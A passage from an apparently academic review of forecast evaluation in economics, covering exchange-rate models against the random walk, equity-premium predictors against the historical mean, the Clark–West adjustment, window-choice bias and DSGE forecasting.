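| Yen, 12 months | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound, 1 month | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound, 12 months | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted, 1 month | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Trade-weighted, 12 months | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The random walk forecast poorly, with an RMSE of 18 per cent for the yen at a one-year horizon, but no model in the table did better. The Diebold–Mariano test did not yet exist, and Meese and Rogoff did not need it for their main conclusion, because a model with larger errors than the benchmark cannot be significantly better. They left open whether the random walk was significantly better than the models.

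They also tried other measures of money, other proxies for expected inflation and several estimation methods. Trying so many versions normally makes a model look better than it is, yet the models beat the random walk only in scattered cases. The largest improvement was for the yen/mark rate, where the sticky-price model had an RMSE of 16.0 per cent at twelve months, compared with 19.4 per cent for the random walk.

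Estimation error is an obvious possible explanation with as few as 45 months of data. It may well explain why a VAR also lost, since the version for the yen had 24 lag coefficients in each equation (six variables with four lags each). Meese and Rogoff tested this explanation for the structural models in a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983). They took the main coefficients from theory and earlier research and estimated only the intercept. No combination of coefficients beat the random walk at horizons under twelve months.

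### What actual inputs can do for a model

Suppose that one input matters, that its next change is unpredictable with variance $v$, and that its true coefficient is $a$. The rest of the movement in the exchange rate has variance $\sigma^2$ and is unrelated to the input. A model with an estimated coefficient $\hat a$ then has these expected errors:

| Forecast | Expected MSE |
|---|---|
| Random walk | $\sigma^2+a^2v$ |
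| Model with the actual input | $\sigma^2+(a-\hat a)^2v$ |
| Model that has to predict the input | $\sigma^2+a^2v$ |

With the actual input, the model beats the random walk whenever $\hat a$ lies between 0 and $2a$. This test is so lenient that, apart from bad luck, a model can fail it only if its coefficient has the wrong sign or is more than twice the correct size, or if the input has no effect. Meese and Rogoff's result is therefore strong evidence that the fitted equations did not describe how exchange rates moved in those years.

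A win would not have been evidence that the models could forecast. If $a=1$, $v=4$ and $\sigma^2=9$, a model with exactly the right coefficient has an MSE of 9 when given the actual input, compared with 13 for the random walk. Without the actual input, the best it can do is predict no change in the input, and its MSE is also 13.

A model given future data could also beat the random walk because of reverse causation. If a central bank raises interest rates because its currency is falling, the actual interest rate contains information about the exchange rate that the model is supposed to forecast. Meese and Rogoff recognized that several of their inputs might respond to the exchange rate and used an estimation method designed to allow for this.

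However, actual inputs do not always improve a forecast. With $\hat a=2.5$ in the same example, the model's MSE is 18 with the actual input and 13 without it, because the wrong coefficient exaggerates the effect of every movement in the input. So the models' loss is evidence against the equations, but it does not prove that the same models would have done even worse with predicted inputs.

### A correct model may forecast almost nothing

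Engel, Mark and West (2007), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think*, argue that beating a random walk is too strong a criterion for accepting a model, because even a correct model should usually have little forecasting power. Engel and West had set out the theory two years earlier. It treats a currency like a share, whose price today reflects what traders expect later:

$$s_t=(1-b)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}b^jE_t f_{t+j}$$

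The fundamentals $f$ combine inputs such as relative money supplies and incomes, $E_t$ denotes traders' expectations at date $t$, and $b$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the future. Suppose that a fraction $\varphi$ of each change in the fundamentals carries over into the next month, plus an unpredictable surprise $\varepsilon$. Working out the expectations gives the next change in the exchange rate:

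$$s_{t+1}-s_t=\frac{\varphi(1-b)(f_t-f_{t-1})+\varepsilon_{t+1}}{1-b\varphi}$$

As $b$ approaches 1, the predictable part disappears and the exchange rate becomes a random walk. Traders have already priced in the changes they expect, so only surprises move the rate. With $\varphi=0.5$ and $b=0.9$, a forecaster who knows the true model can predict only 0.3 per cent of the variance of monthly changes. If the forecaster has to estimate one coefficient from $T$ months, estimation error adds roughly $1/T$ to the MSE. The correct model would then need about 300 months of data before its expected MSE fell below the random walk's, and Meese and Rogoff's first forecasts used only 45.

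This argument is a good defence of models that have to forecast with today's data, but it only partly covers Meese and Rogoff's models. In the example, a model given next month's actual fundamentals can calculate the surprise and predict the exchange rate exactly. The defence therefore applies to their models only if traders react to news that the inputs do not yet show, such as a hint about next year's monetary policy. Engel and colleagues present evidence that exchange rates incorporate such news. If so, it is fairer to judge the models by how currencies respond to economic announcements, one of several alternatives that Engel and colleagues discuss.

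### Longer horizons and pooled countries

Engel and colleagues also report that models forecast better at long horizons and when estimated on several countries together. Meese and Rogoff's companion study had already found that the random walk no longer consistently had the lowest RMSE at horizons of two to three years. In *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, Rogoff (2008) recalls this result and the success at long horizons that Nelson Mark published in 1995.

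A long-horizon regression relates the change in the exchange rate over several years to the initial gap between the rate and the level that fundamentals imply. If 2 per cent of the remaining gap closes each month, noise will hide the effect over a single month. After three years, 52 per cent of the initial gap has closed, 26 times as much as in the first month, while the typical size of the accumulated noise has grown only sixfold.

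Significance is difficult to test here because ten years of monthly data contain 85 three-year changes but only about three that do not overlap, so one long swing in the dollar can determine the result. The regression also assumes that the gap between the exchange rate and the fundamentals eventually closes. If that gap can grow without limit, ordinary significance thresholds are misleading.

In *Was It Real?* (1985), Meese and Rogoff used a test that remains valid for overlapping forecasts, and they extended their data. Between November 1980 and June 1984, some structural models had a lower RMSE than the random walk, but only the result for the yen came close to significance.

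Rogoff and Stavrakeva (2008), in *The Continuing Puzzle of Short Horizon Exchange Rate Forecasting*, argue that many studies overstated even thin positive results at short horizons. One reason is that researchers misread tests for nested models. A structural model nests the random walk if setting its coefficients to zero gives a forecast of no change. Even if the true coefficients are zero, the estimated ones are not, and they add noise to the forecasts. The widely used Clark–West test therefore compares the random walk's MSE with an adjusted figure:

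$$\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}-\text{average}\left(\text{model forecast}-\text{random-walk forecast}\right)^2$$

If the random walk has an MSE of 10, the model has an MSE of 10.5 and the average squared difference between their forecasts is 1.5, the model's adjusted MSE is 10.5 − 1.5 = 9, which is lower than the random walk's. This can be evidence that the model's inputs contain useful information, but the model's actual forecasts were still less accurate than the random walk's.

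Rogoff and Stavrakeva improved forecasts somewhat by pooling countries and allowing for shocks common to them. The improvement was not entirely robust to the forecast window, and much of it seemed to come from non-structural factors.

Yin-Wong Cheung, Menzie Chinn and Antonio Garcia Pascual ran the same kind of test on a wider range of models in 2005, at horizons of one, four and twenty quarters. No model consistently beat the random walk by MSE, though some predicted the direction of change better. Earlier researchers had commonly estimated the long-run relationship between exchange rates and fundamentals from the entire sample, then treated it as something a forecaster would have known at the time. This full-sample fitting favours the candidate model rather than the benchmark. Cheung and his co-authors instead updated their estimate of the relationship as new data arrived.

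### How a choice of window can produce a win

A researcher must choose how many observations to use before the first forecast. This window sets where the sample splits between fitting and testing and, with rolling fitting, how much history each later forecast uses. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists exchange-rate studies with windows from 93 months to 104 quarters (26 years). Most papers report only one window, and readers cannot tell how many others the researcher tried.

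Rossi and Inoue simulated samples of 200 observations in which neither forecast had a true advantage. They counted how often a researcher who searched across windows and reported only the best one would find a difference at the 5 per cent level.

| Windows tried | Nested models | Non-nested models |
|---|---|---|
| One, of 40 observations | 6% | 4% |
| Best of five | 15% | 13% |
| Best of all 141 from 30 to 170 | 20% | 18% |

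The rates rise slowly because neighbouring windows produce similar forecasts. Trying five windows causes most of the increase, and a larger sample does not remove it. In very long samples, searching all windows between 15 and 85 per cent of the data raises the rate for the Diebold–Mariano test to 26 per cent.

Choosing a single window without a search can cause the opposite error, missing a predictor that works. In another simulation, a predictor was useful for the first 80 of 200 periods and then stopped working. A window of 20 observations detected it in 93 per cent of samples, but a window of 120 detected it in only 21 per cent because the predictor had failed before the first forecast.

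Rossi and Inoue's solution is to calculate the test statistic for every window in a fixed range, normally 15 to 85 per cent of the sample, and take either the largest value or the average. Each version has its own threshold. For a two-sided Diebold–Mariano test at the 5 per cent level, the largest absolute value has to exceed 2.75 instead of 1.96. Fixing the range in advance prevents researchers from searching over ranges instead.

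They applied the method to monthly dollar exchange rates from 1973 to 2008, using two models that include the random walk as a special case. One predicts the next change from the difference between two countries' interest rates. The other uses the differences in inflation and in the output gap (how far output is from its trend), the two variables central banks respond to under a Taylor rule. Unlike Meese and Rogoff's models, both use inputs from the month before the outcome. The table shows the number of countries for which each model did significantly better than the random walk at the 5 per cent level.

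| Test | Interest-rate model, 8 countries | Taylor-rule model, 9 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Single window of 120 months | 2 | 2 |
| Largest statistic over all windows | 6 | 7 |
| Average statistic over all windows | 1 | 3 |

Rossi and Inoue conclude that the evidence for predictability becomes much stronger once the test considers all windows. The middle row supports this, but it shows only that some window worked. For Britain, the interest-rate model's largest statistic was 9.1, which is significant. But its average was −11.7, and its value at 120 months was −20.6. A forecaster who did not already know the right window would probably have chosen a bad one. The successes came mostly at short windows, as expected if the relationships kept changing.

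Rogoff and Stavrakeva's warning also applies to the statistic in these tests, so a significant value does not mean that the model had smaller errors. Another problem is that the Taylor-rule model uses seasonally adjusted output data, which Meese and Rogoff had avoided to keep later information out.

Besides searching over windows, a researcher can find a model that appears to beat the random walk by choosing when the test ends, or by searching across countries and models. The dollar rose strongly in the early 1980s and fell after early 1985, so a model that always forecast a stronger dollar would look excellent in a test that stopped at the peak. Rossi and Inoue's thresholds do not adjust for these other choices.

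### A better fit for the dollar since 1999

Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, report that a fairly standard model now explains the dollar well. The model relates monthly changes in the exchange rate to real interest rates, inflation, the American trade balance, the previous real exchange rate, and measures of global risk and of demand for safe, easily traded assets. For seven currencies from 1999 to 2023, it accounts for between 24 and 38 per cent of the variance of monthly changes. A version without the measure of demand for safe assets accounts for only 5 to 14 per cent in 1973–1998. Engel and Wu attribute the improvement to central banks' adoption of inflation targets, which left less room for self-fulfilling expectations.

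These figures are in-sample, and so is a chart that adds up the fitted monthly changes and compares them with actual exchange rates, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.92. Least squares with a constant makes the fitted and actual changes add up to the same total, so the two lines must have the same net change from the start of the sample to the end, even if the model fits badly in between.

Engel and Wu also ran an out-of-sample test in the style of Meese and Rogoff. They predicted each month from March 1993 to August 2023 using coefficients estimated on the previous 240 months. At first the model beat the random walk only for the Canadian dollar, but by the end it beat it for all seven currencies. They describe the final results as significant at the 1 per cent level, with Clark–West statistics above 1.96, but 1.96 is the critical value for the 2.5 per cent level in a one-sided test.

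The coefficients in this test are out-of-sample, but most of the inputs come from the month being predicted, including its interest rates, inflation, trade balance and risk measure. Meese and Rogoff's models had the same advantage and lost, so the win is evidence that the relationship has become stronger or more stable, though it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the dollar. A forecaster would also have had to predict the risk measure, because it comes from corporate bond spreads, which react to financial stress at the same time as currencies do. Much of the research linking the dollar to global stress has appeared since 2000, so a forecaster in 1993 would have had less reason to include the measure.

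The model still fits the yen and the Swiss franc poorly, explaining only about a tenth of the variance in-sample. Engel and Wu treat them separately because both countries had long deflations, intervened heavily in currency markets and, like the United States, attract investors in a crisis. These reasons are plausible, but the yen was one of the three currencies in the original test, and leaving it out makes the overall record look better.

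The benchmark could also be tougher. Engel and Wu use monthly average exchange rates. Meese and Rogoff mostly used rates from a single day, because averaging a random walk makes its changes partly predictable. If a currency follows a random walk from day to day, predicting next month's average from the rate on the last day of this month gives half the MSE of predicting it from this month's average. That 50 per cent reduction requires no economic data and is larger than the share of variance that the model explains for any of the seven currencies.

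## Stock returns: success in-sample and failure out-of-sample

The hardest simple benchmark to beat for stock returns is the average of past returns, whereas for exchange rates it was a forecast of no change. Many published predictors fitted past returns well enough to pass a significance test, but few of them beat that average out-of-sample. Economists disagree about whether this discredits the predictors or the out-of-sample tests.

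### Predictors against the historical mean

The equity premium is the return on shares minus the return on a safe short-term asset such as Treasury bills. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested most of the predictors that economists had proposed for the US premium. They used annual data from as early as 1872, depending on the series, up to 2005. The premium averaged 4.85 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 17.79 percentage points, so any predictable part is hard to detect.

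Each candidate is a regression of the premium on one predictor from the year before:

$$r_t=\gamma_0+\gamma_1x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

The predictors included interest rates, inflation, volatility, how many new shares companies issue, and the ratios of dividends and earnings to share prices. A "kitchen sink" regression used nearly all of them at once. The benchmark was the historical mean of the premium up to the forecast origin. Welch and Goyal refitted both the regressions and the benchmark every year and began forecasting after 20 years of data.

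They scored the forecasts with an out-of-sample R². In the version that Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, use, it is

$$R^2_{OS}=1-\frac{\sum_t(r_t-\hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t(r_t-\bar r_t)^2}$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the candidate's forecast and $\bar r_t$ is the historical mean, both estimated on data up to $t-1$. The measure is 1 minus the ratio of the candidate's MSE to the benchmark's. A value of 2 per cent means the candidate's MSE was 2 per cent lower than the benchmark's, and a negative value means it was higher. Welch and Goyal also make a small deduction for the number of parameters.

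Twelve of their 17 annual models were not significant even in-sample, including those based on the dividend–price and earnings–price ratios. The other five were the kitchen-sink model and the four in this table, which gives each R² in per cent.

| Predictor | In-sample | Out-of-sample | Out-of-sample, last 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book value relative to market value | 3.20 | −1.72 | −29.31 |
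| Investment relative to capital | 6.63 | −1.77 | −18.02 |
| Net share issues relative to market value | 8.15 | −5.07 | −8.63 |
| Shares as a fraction of all new securities | 9.15 | 2.04 | −15.33 |

Only the last predictor was significant out-of-sample, and that was because of the oil-shock recession of 1973–75. The kitchen-sink regression had the highest in-sample R² of the five, 13.81 per cent, but its out-of-sample R² was −139 per cent, so its MSE was more than twice the benchmark's. It required estimating over a dozen coefficients from a few decades of annual data.

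One well-known success, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson's predictor *cay*, depended on later data. It measures how far consumption is from its usual relationship with wealth and income. Lettau and Ludvigson estimated that relationship on the full sample and refitted only the final regression as new data arrived. Welch and Goyal's version of this test gives an out-of-sample R² of 16.78 per cent. When they estimated the relationship only on data available at each forecast origin, the R² was −4.33 per cent. Here the full-sample fitting helped the candidate predictor rather than the benchmark, and it accounted for all of the predictor's advantage.

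### Why a small R² can be valuable

An R² of 1 per cent sounds negligible, but an investor can adjust a portfolio at every forecast, so small predictable differences add up. Campbell and Thompson work out how much they are worth. Suppose next month's premium is

$$r_{t+1}=\mu+x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where $x_t$ is a signal that averages zero and $\varepsilon$ is unpredictable. The investor weighs expected return against variance, with risk aversion $\gamma$. Without the signal, the investor always holds the same fraction of wealth in shares and earns an average premium of $S^2/\gamma$. $S$ is the Sharpe ratio, the average premium divided by its standard deviation. An investor who sees the signal holds more shares when $x_t$ is high, and earns

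$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2+R^2}{1-R^2}$$

When $R^2$ and the squared Sharpe ratio $S^2$ are both small, the signal raises the average premium earned by a proportion of roughly $R^2/S^2$. $R^2$ should therefore be compared with $S^2$, which was only about 1.2 per cent in monthly data since 1871. Campbell and Thompson obtained a monthly $R^2$ of 0.43 per cent with a ten-year average of earnings relative to price, enough to raise the average premium by 0.43/1.2, or 36 per cent. For an investor with $\gamma=3$, that is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

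Part of this gain is a reward for taking more risk, and the calculation leaves out trading costs. It also assumes that the investor knows the true relationship, and relying on a poor estimate of it can leave the investor worse off. In 1980–2005, the unrestricted monthly regression on the dividend–price ratio had an out-of-sample R² of −1.30 per cent, and following it would have been as bad for this investor as paying a fee of 3.69 per cent a year. Welch and Goyal add that some predictors with larger errors than the historical mean still produced gains, because they led the investor to hold more shares in a century when shares did well.

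By the same arithmetic, a very high R² is suspicious. Campbell and Thompson point out that a regression with an R² that high would be "too profitable to believe".

### Restrictions from theory

Campbell and Thompson accepted that many unrestricted regressions forecast poorly, but argued that no sensible investor would have used them in that form. In the early 1930s, for example, shares were cheap relative to earnings, which should have meant a high forecast return, but the regression fitted to earlier data happened to have a negative coefficient and so forecast a negative premium. Campbell and Thompson therefore used the historical mean when a coefficient had the wrong sign, and replaced negative forecasts of the premium with zero.

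The table shows the effect on the monthly out-of-sample R², in per cent.

| Predictor | Unrestricted | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | −0.65 | 0.08 |
| Ten-year earnings relative to price | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Treasury-bill rate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Long-term bond yield | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| Consumption, wealth and income | −1.36 | 0.27 |
| Inflation | −0.22 | −0.17 |

The number of predictors with a positive R² rose from five to eight out of 12. The rules may have used a little information from the test years, since the paper defines a wrong sign as one that differs from the "theoretically expected sign estimated over the full sample". For the ratios of dividends and earnings to prices, theory alone would have given the same sign.

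Theory can also replace the estimated coefficients altogether, so that no regression is needed. For a company that grows steadily, the expected return equals the dividend yield plus the growth rate, and growth comes from retained profits. With a dividend yield of 3 per cent, half of profits retained and a return on equity of 8 per cent, the forecast is 3 + 0.5 × 8, or 7 per cent. In the simplest version, Campbell and Thompson used the ten-year earnings yield itself as the forecast, which raised its monthly R² from 0.32 to 0.97 per cent. They explain that even a false restriction helps if it reduces estimation error by more than it adds bias. But for annual returns, fixing the coefficients in this way lowered the dividend–price ratio's R² from 5.53 to 2.20 per cent.

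Welch and Goyal agreed that truncating negative forecasts was reasonable, but found the improvement fragile. The rule replaced 54 per cent of one dividend model's monthly forecasts with zero. For another predictor, which compares the prices of high-risk and low-risk shares, truncation in 66 months between 1957 and 1963 determined whether it beat the mean over the whole period. They also tested a monthly model based on consumption, wealth and income, whose data come out one or two months late. An investor gained the equivalent of 0.06 per cent a month with immediate access to the data, but lost 0.12 per cent with a one-month delay.

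Four predictors were significant both in-sample and out-of-sample under Campbell and Thompson's rules, but none beat the historical mean over the last 30 years of data. Campbell and Thompson's own results for separate periods are less bleak, but they also show a decline. The annual dividend–price regression had an R² of 9.95 per cent in 1927–56, 9.46 per cent in 1956–80 and −16.19 per cent in 1980–2005.

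### The predictors published since 2008

In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021, using the original 17 variables and 29 from 26 later papers. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant in-sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out-of-sample. Fewer than ten of the 29 therefore passed both tests, even though the samples still included the years in which researchers had discovered them.

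An earlier draft of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, lists results for individual variables using data to 2020. Accruals, the part of company profits not yet received in cash, did best, with an annual out-of-sample R² of 16.68 per cent in one test and 12.49 per cent in another. Investment relative to capital, which had failed in the earlier annual test, succeeded in quarterly data with an R² of 2.26 per cent. The fraction of new securities issued as shares, the only annual success in the original study, had a negative R² in both tests. For *cay*, the quarterly in-sample R² had fallen to 0.17 per cent, and the out-of-sample figure was −11.57 per cent.

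### Nested models and the Clark–West adjustment

Setting $\gamma_1=0$ turns each of these regressions into the historical mean, so the two models are nested, like the exchange-rate models and the random walk. If the predictor is useless, the noise in its estimated coefficient again handicaps the larger model, and a little algebra shows by how much. Let $e_N$ be the benchmark's error, $e_A$ the candidate's error, and $g$ the candidate's forecast minus the benchmark's. Then $e_A=e_N-g$, and squaring and averaging over the test dates gives

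$$\text{MSE}_A=\text{MSE}_N-2\,\overline{e_Ng}+\overline{g^2}$$

where a bar denotes an average. If the benchmark is correct, nothing known at the forecast origin can predict its error. The difference $g$ uses only information from the origin, so the middle term averages zero. (This is exact for a benchmark with no estimated parameters, such as a random walk, and a good approximation for a historical mean.) The last term cannot be negative. On average, then, a useless predictor makes the candidate's MSE larger by $\overline{g^2}$.

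Todd Clark and Kenneth West's adjustment removes this amount, which leaves

$$\text{MSE}_N-\left(\text{MSE}_A-\overline{g^2}\right)=2\,\overline{e_Ng}$$

The right-hand side is positive if the candidate tended to differ from the benchmark in the right direction, even if by too much. For simplicity, the historical mean in this invented example is always 5 per cent.

| Year | Premium | Benchmark error | Candidate forecast | Candidate error | g | 2 × benchmark error × g |
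|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | −7 | −12 | 7 | −14 | 2 | −48 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 | −4 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 3 | −2 | 11 | −8 | 6 | −24 |

The benchmark's MSE is 66 and the candidate's is 78, so the out-of-sample R² is −18 per cent. Subtracting the average of $g^2$, which is 30, from the candidate's MSE gives an adjusted MSE of 48. This is 18 below the benchmark's MSE, and the same difference is the average of the last column. Dividing it by its standard error of 31.7 gives a test statistic of 0.57, below the one-sided normal threshold of 1.64, so the four years provide no real evidence that the predictor works.

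The ordinary Diebold–Mariano thresholds do not suit nested models. If the benchmark is correct, the two forecasts become identical as data accumulate, and the loss differential and its variance both shrink to zero. Welch and Goyal therefore took their thresholds from simulated histories in which returns were unpredictable. The simulated forecasts contain the same kind of estimation error as the real ones, so the thresholds allow for it, and a predictor can be significant even with a slightly negative R². For example, a regression on three years of earnings relative to price was significant at the 10 per cent level with an R² of −1.05 per cent. Estimation error therefore cannot explain why so many predictors failed their significance tests.

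Estimation error does affect how to read the R² values. By the simple formula, estimating one extra parameter from $T$ years of data adds about $1/T$ to the candidate's relative MSE. For forecasts that begin after 20 years and end after 133, a useless predictor would therefore have an average R² of about −1.7 per cent. The dividend–price ratio's −2.06 per cent is close to that. Campbell and Thompson acknowledge that an R² of zero is weak evidence of predictability, but they set the point aside because they wanted to know which forecasts had been more accurate. An investor would want to know the same, and the unadjusted R² is the right measure for that.

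The adjustment does not apply to Klimek and colleagues' main comparison, because their input–output model does not contain the ARIMA benchmark as a special case. In that comparison, the estimation error came from the benchmark.

### The case for in-sample tests

Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, challenged the common view that a result that holds only in-sample is probably spurious. They call a test unreliable if it finds predictability more often than its stated error rate when none exists. By that standard, an ordinary in-sample test is reliable. Useless variables improve the fit, but the thresholds of the *t* and *F* tests already account for this.

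Data mining, such as trying several predictors and reporting only the one that worked, makes an in-sample test unreliable. Inoue and Kilian argue that out-of-sample tests have the same weakness. A researcher can see how the model performed out-of-sample and try another predictor before publishing. Welch and Goyal concede that their test is not truly out-of-sample, because it uses the data that established the predictors. In principle, stricter thresholds can correct either kind of test for the search for predictors.

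If in-sample and out-of-sample tests are equally reliable, the better test is the one that detects real predictability more often. Inoue and Kilian compared them in large-sample simulations with a persistent predictor, similar to the dividend–price ratio. With a single predictor, the in-sample tests had higher power than every out-of-sample test they considered, at every strength of predictability and every split of the sample. When they allowed for a search over two predictors, a one-sided in-sample test still always had the highest power, but the two-sided version sometimes had lower power than out-of-sample tests with recursive fitting. In the published version, Inoue and Kilian (2005) attribute the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample results to the low power of out-of-sample tests. They conclude that neither data mining nor unmodelled structural change under the null hypothesis plausibly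 explains it.

Diebold reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of model comparison. For two nested linear models with normally distributed errors, the full-sample *F* test is the most powerful test, and splitting the sample throws information away. For larger sets of models he recommends the Akaike criterion or the Schwarz criterion, which multiplies the in-sample MSE by $T^{k/T}$ for $k$ parameters. With 78 annual observations, an additional predictor has to lower the MSE by more than 2.5 per cent to improve the Akaike criterion and by more than 5.4 per cent to improve the Schwarz criterion.

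In Welch and Goyal's annual results, both measures of share issuance lowered the in-sample MSE by 9 to 10 per cent, and investment relative to capital by about 8 per cent. All three satisfy even the stricter of these criteria, which requires a reduction of 6.8 per cent for the shorter investment series. Book-to-market satisfies only Akaike's criterion. A researcher following Diebold would therefore keep at least three of the four predictors, whereas one using the out-of-sample test would keep one. However, these criteria depend on the researcher counting every model tried, and nobody knows how many predictors economists discarded before publishing these.

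### Using the full sample for one model or both

Diebold would fit both models to the full sample, whereas Klimek and colleagues fitted only the benchmark to it. The table shows why the difference matters. It uses the simple formulas for estimation error and assumes a useless predictor, 50 observations and noise with a variance of 1. The benchmark has one parameter and the candidate has two.

| Fitted to the full sample | Benchmark's expected MSE | Candidate's expected MSE | Implied R² |
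|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 0.98 | 0.96 | 2.0% |
| Neither model | 1.02 | 1.04 | −2.0% |
| Only the benchmark | 0.98 | 1.04 | −6.1% |
| Only the candidate | 1.02 | 0.96 | 5.9% |

The predictor is useless in all four rows. In the first two, the bias is small and its size is known, so a researcher can correct it with a penalty or with Clark and West's adjustment. Fitting only one model to the full sample triples the bias, and no standard threshold applies to such a comparison. The fourth row corresponds to *cay* with coefficients estimated on the full sample.

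A benchmark can also fairly use more data than the candidate, provided a forecaster at the time would have had that data. Campbell and Thompson estimated the historical mean on returns since 1871, even for predictors whose data began in the 1920s or later. This gave the benchmark much more data, but a forecaster could have used the same early returns.

### The case for out-of-sample tests

In *Comment*, a reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann defend out-of-sample tests as a protection against data mining. They base this on the asymmetry in the table's first two rows, which means that a researcher searching for a model that does well by luck starts with an advantage in-sample and a handicap out-of-sample.

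They simulated a search through many regressions, each on four useless predictors, with a noise variance of 1. A single regression has a 5 per cent chance of beating the true model's in-sample sum of squared errors by at least 9.49, the usual threshold. To have the same chance of beating the true model by that much out-of-sample, the researcher has to try every combination of four predictors from a pool of 20, or 4,845 regressions. In-sample, a search over a pool of 25 produces a false finding more than 70 per cent of the time.

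This does not contradict Inoue and Kilian, who assume that researchers adjust their significance thresholds for the search. Few do, and readers usually cannot tell how large the search was. With ordinary thresholds, data mining is much less likely to produce a spuriously significant result out of sample than in sample. But this is because estimation error raises the larger model's out-of-sample MSE, and the Clark–West test corrects for that increase. Hansen and Timmermann note that their own argument for out-of-sample tests is much weaker once a researcher compensates larger models for their complexity. A significant Clark–West statistic therefore protects less against data mining than a lower MSE does.

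They recommend reporting both kinds of result, and they think a good out-of-sample result is more likely to be spurious when the in-sample fit is poor. In the draft with data to 2020, for example, a predictor that Rapach, Ringgenberg and Zhou published in 2016 had a significant out-of-sample R² of 0.74 per cent, but its in-sample coefficient was not significant.

Another argument for out-of-sample tests is that relationships can change. Welch and Goyal use the test to check whether a model that looks good in-sample is stable. They reply to the criticism about power in two ways. First, power matters only for models that are significant in-sample, since nobody would propose the others. In simulations of a stable relationship, the out-of-sample test detected the book-to-market predictor in 42 per cent of all samples but in 67 per cent of those with a significant in-sample result. For investment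 relative to capital and net share issues, the test detected the predictor in 77 and 78 per cent of such samples, respectively. Second, if the three tests were independent, stable predictors would all fail less than 2 per cent of the time. The true figure is higher because the tests use the same stock returns.

Their second reply concerns timing. Low power comes from estimation error, which is largest when the forecaster has little data, so a stable model should forecast badly at first and better later. These predictors instead did better at first and worse later. By the last 30 years, the dividend–price regression had over a century of data, and a simple formula implies that estimation error alone would have produced an R² of about −1 per cent, but the actual figure was −15.14 per cent. The formula is too optimistic here because the ratio moved far outside its earlier range in the 1990s,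 but the late failures are still much better evidence of a changed relationship than of a weak test.

Inoue and Kilian answer that structural change can also favour in-sample tests. If a predictor worked for only part of the sample, a full-sample test will detect it given enough data, whereas an out-of-sample test may miss it, depending on when the change came. The full-sample test then correctly shows that returns were once predictable, but not whether they still are. To find that out, an investor has to examine the errors in date order, which is the use of out-of-sample exercises that Diebold accepts. He cites work by Rapach and co-authors, who found that stock returns were predictable in recessions but not in expansions. Welch and Goyal's year-by-year charts showed how much of the apparent predictability came from 1973–75, which a single R² for the whole period would have hidden.

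## Macroeconomic simulation models against autoregressions

Central banks' economic models had a better record than stock-return predictors, most of which lost to a simple average. In published tests, the central banks' models usually matched or beat statistical methods and official forecasts. But a model can match other forecasts and still be inaccurate. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, found that a standard model of this type forecast American inflation and growth very poorly, and that statistical and official forecasts did equally poorly.

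### Winning when no method forecasts well

A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model describes households and firms that plan ahead and a central bank that sets interest rates. The modeller solves for the prices and quantities at which all their plans are compatible, and random shocks then move the economy around that path. In a column about their work, Edge and Gürkaynak recall that economists saw the success of DSGE models relative to other methods as evidence that the models captured how the economy moves.

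Suppose inflation varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 point. An autoregression has an RMSE of 1.02 and a DSGE model has 0.98, and with enough data the difference is statistically significant. A forecaster who always predicted the average would have an RMSE of 1.00. The DSGE model's MSE is therefore only 4 per cent lower than that of a constant, and a central banker who uses the model is almost as uncertain about inflation as before. Readers can see this only if a researcher reports accuracy against a constant as well as against rival methods.

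Poor forecasts do not refute the model either. Suppose that inflation would miss its 2 per cent target by a predictable amount $x$ if the central bank did nothing, and that the bank offsets a share $k$ of it:

$$\pi=2+(1-k)x+\varepsilon$$

If $x$ has a variance of 4 and the surprise $\varepsilon$ a variance of 1, a forecaster who knows the true model can predict 80 per cent of the variance of inflation when $k=0$ but only 4 per cent when $k=0.9$. Edge and Gürkaynak note that their DSGE model also implies that deviations of inflation should be unpredictable under strong monetary policy. But a wrong model may imply the same. They conclude that forecasting ability during the Great Moderation, the calm period after the mid-1980s, is not a good way to judge models.

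### Vintages of data

A vintage is a data set as it stood on a particular date. To compare a model fairly with past official forecasts, a researcher has to give the model the vintage that officials had, including the rough first estimate for the latest quarter. Testing on today's revised figures helps an autoregression too, but not necessarily as much as it helps a model that uses dozens of series and can gain from revisions to all of them.

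The outcome also depends on the vintage and source of the growth data. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts for Austria in 2011 and 2016–2019 had an average absolute error of 0.64 percentage points against the latest figures from Austria's statistical office and 0.78 against a series from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Growth in 2019 was 1.8 per cent in the Austrian series and 1.4 per cent in Eurostat's. A model could therefore appear to beat the IMF by a tenth of a point only because its forecasts and the IMF's were scored against different series.

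### An agent-based model of Austria

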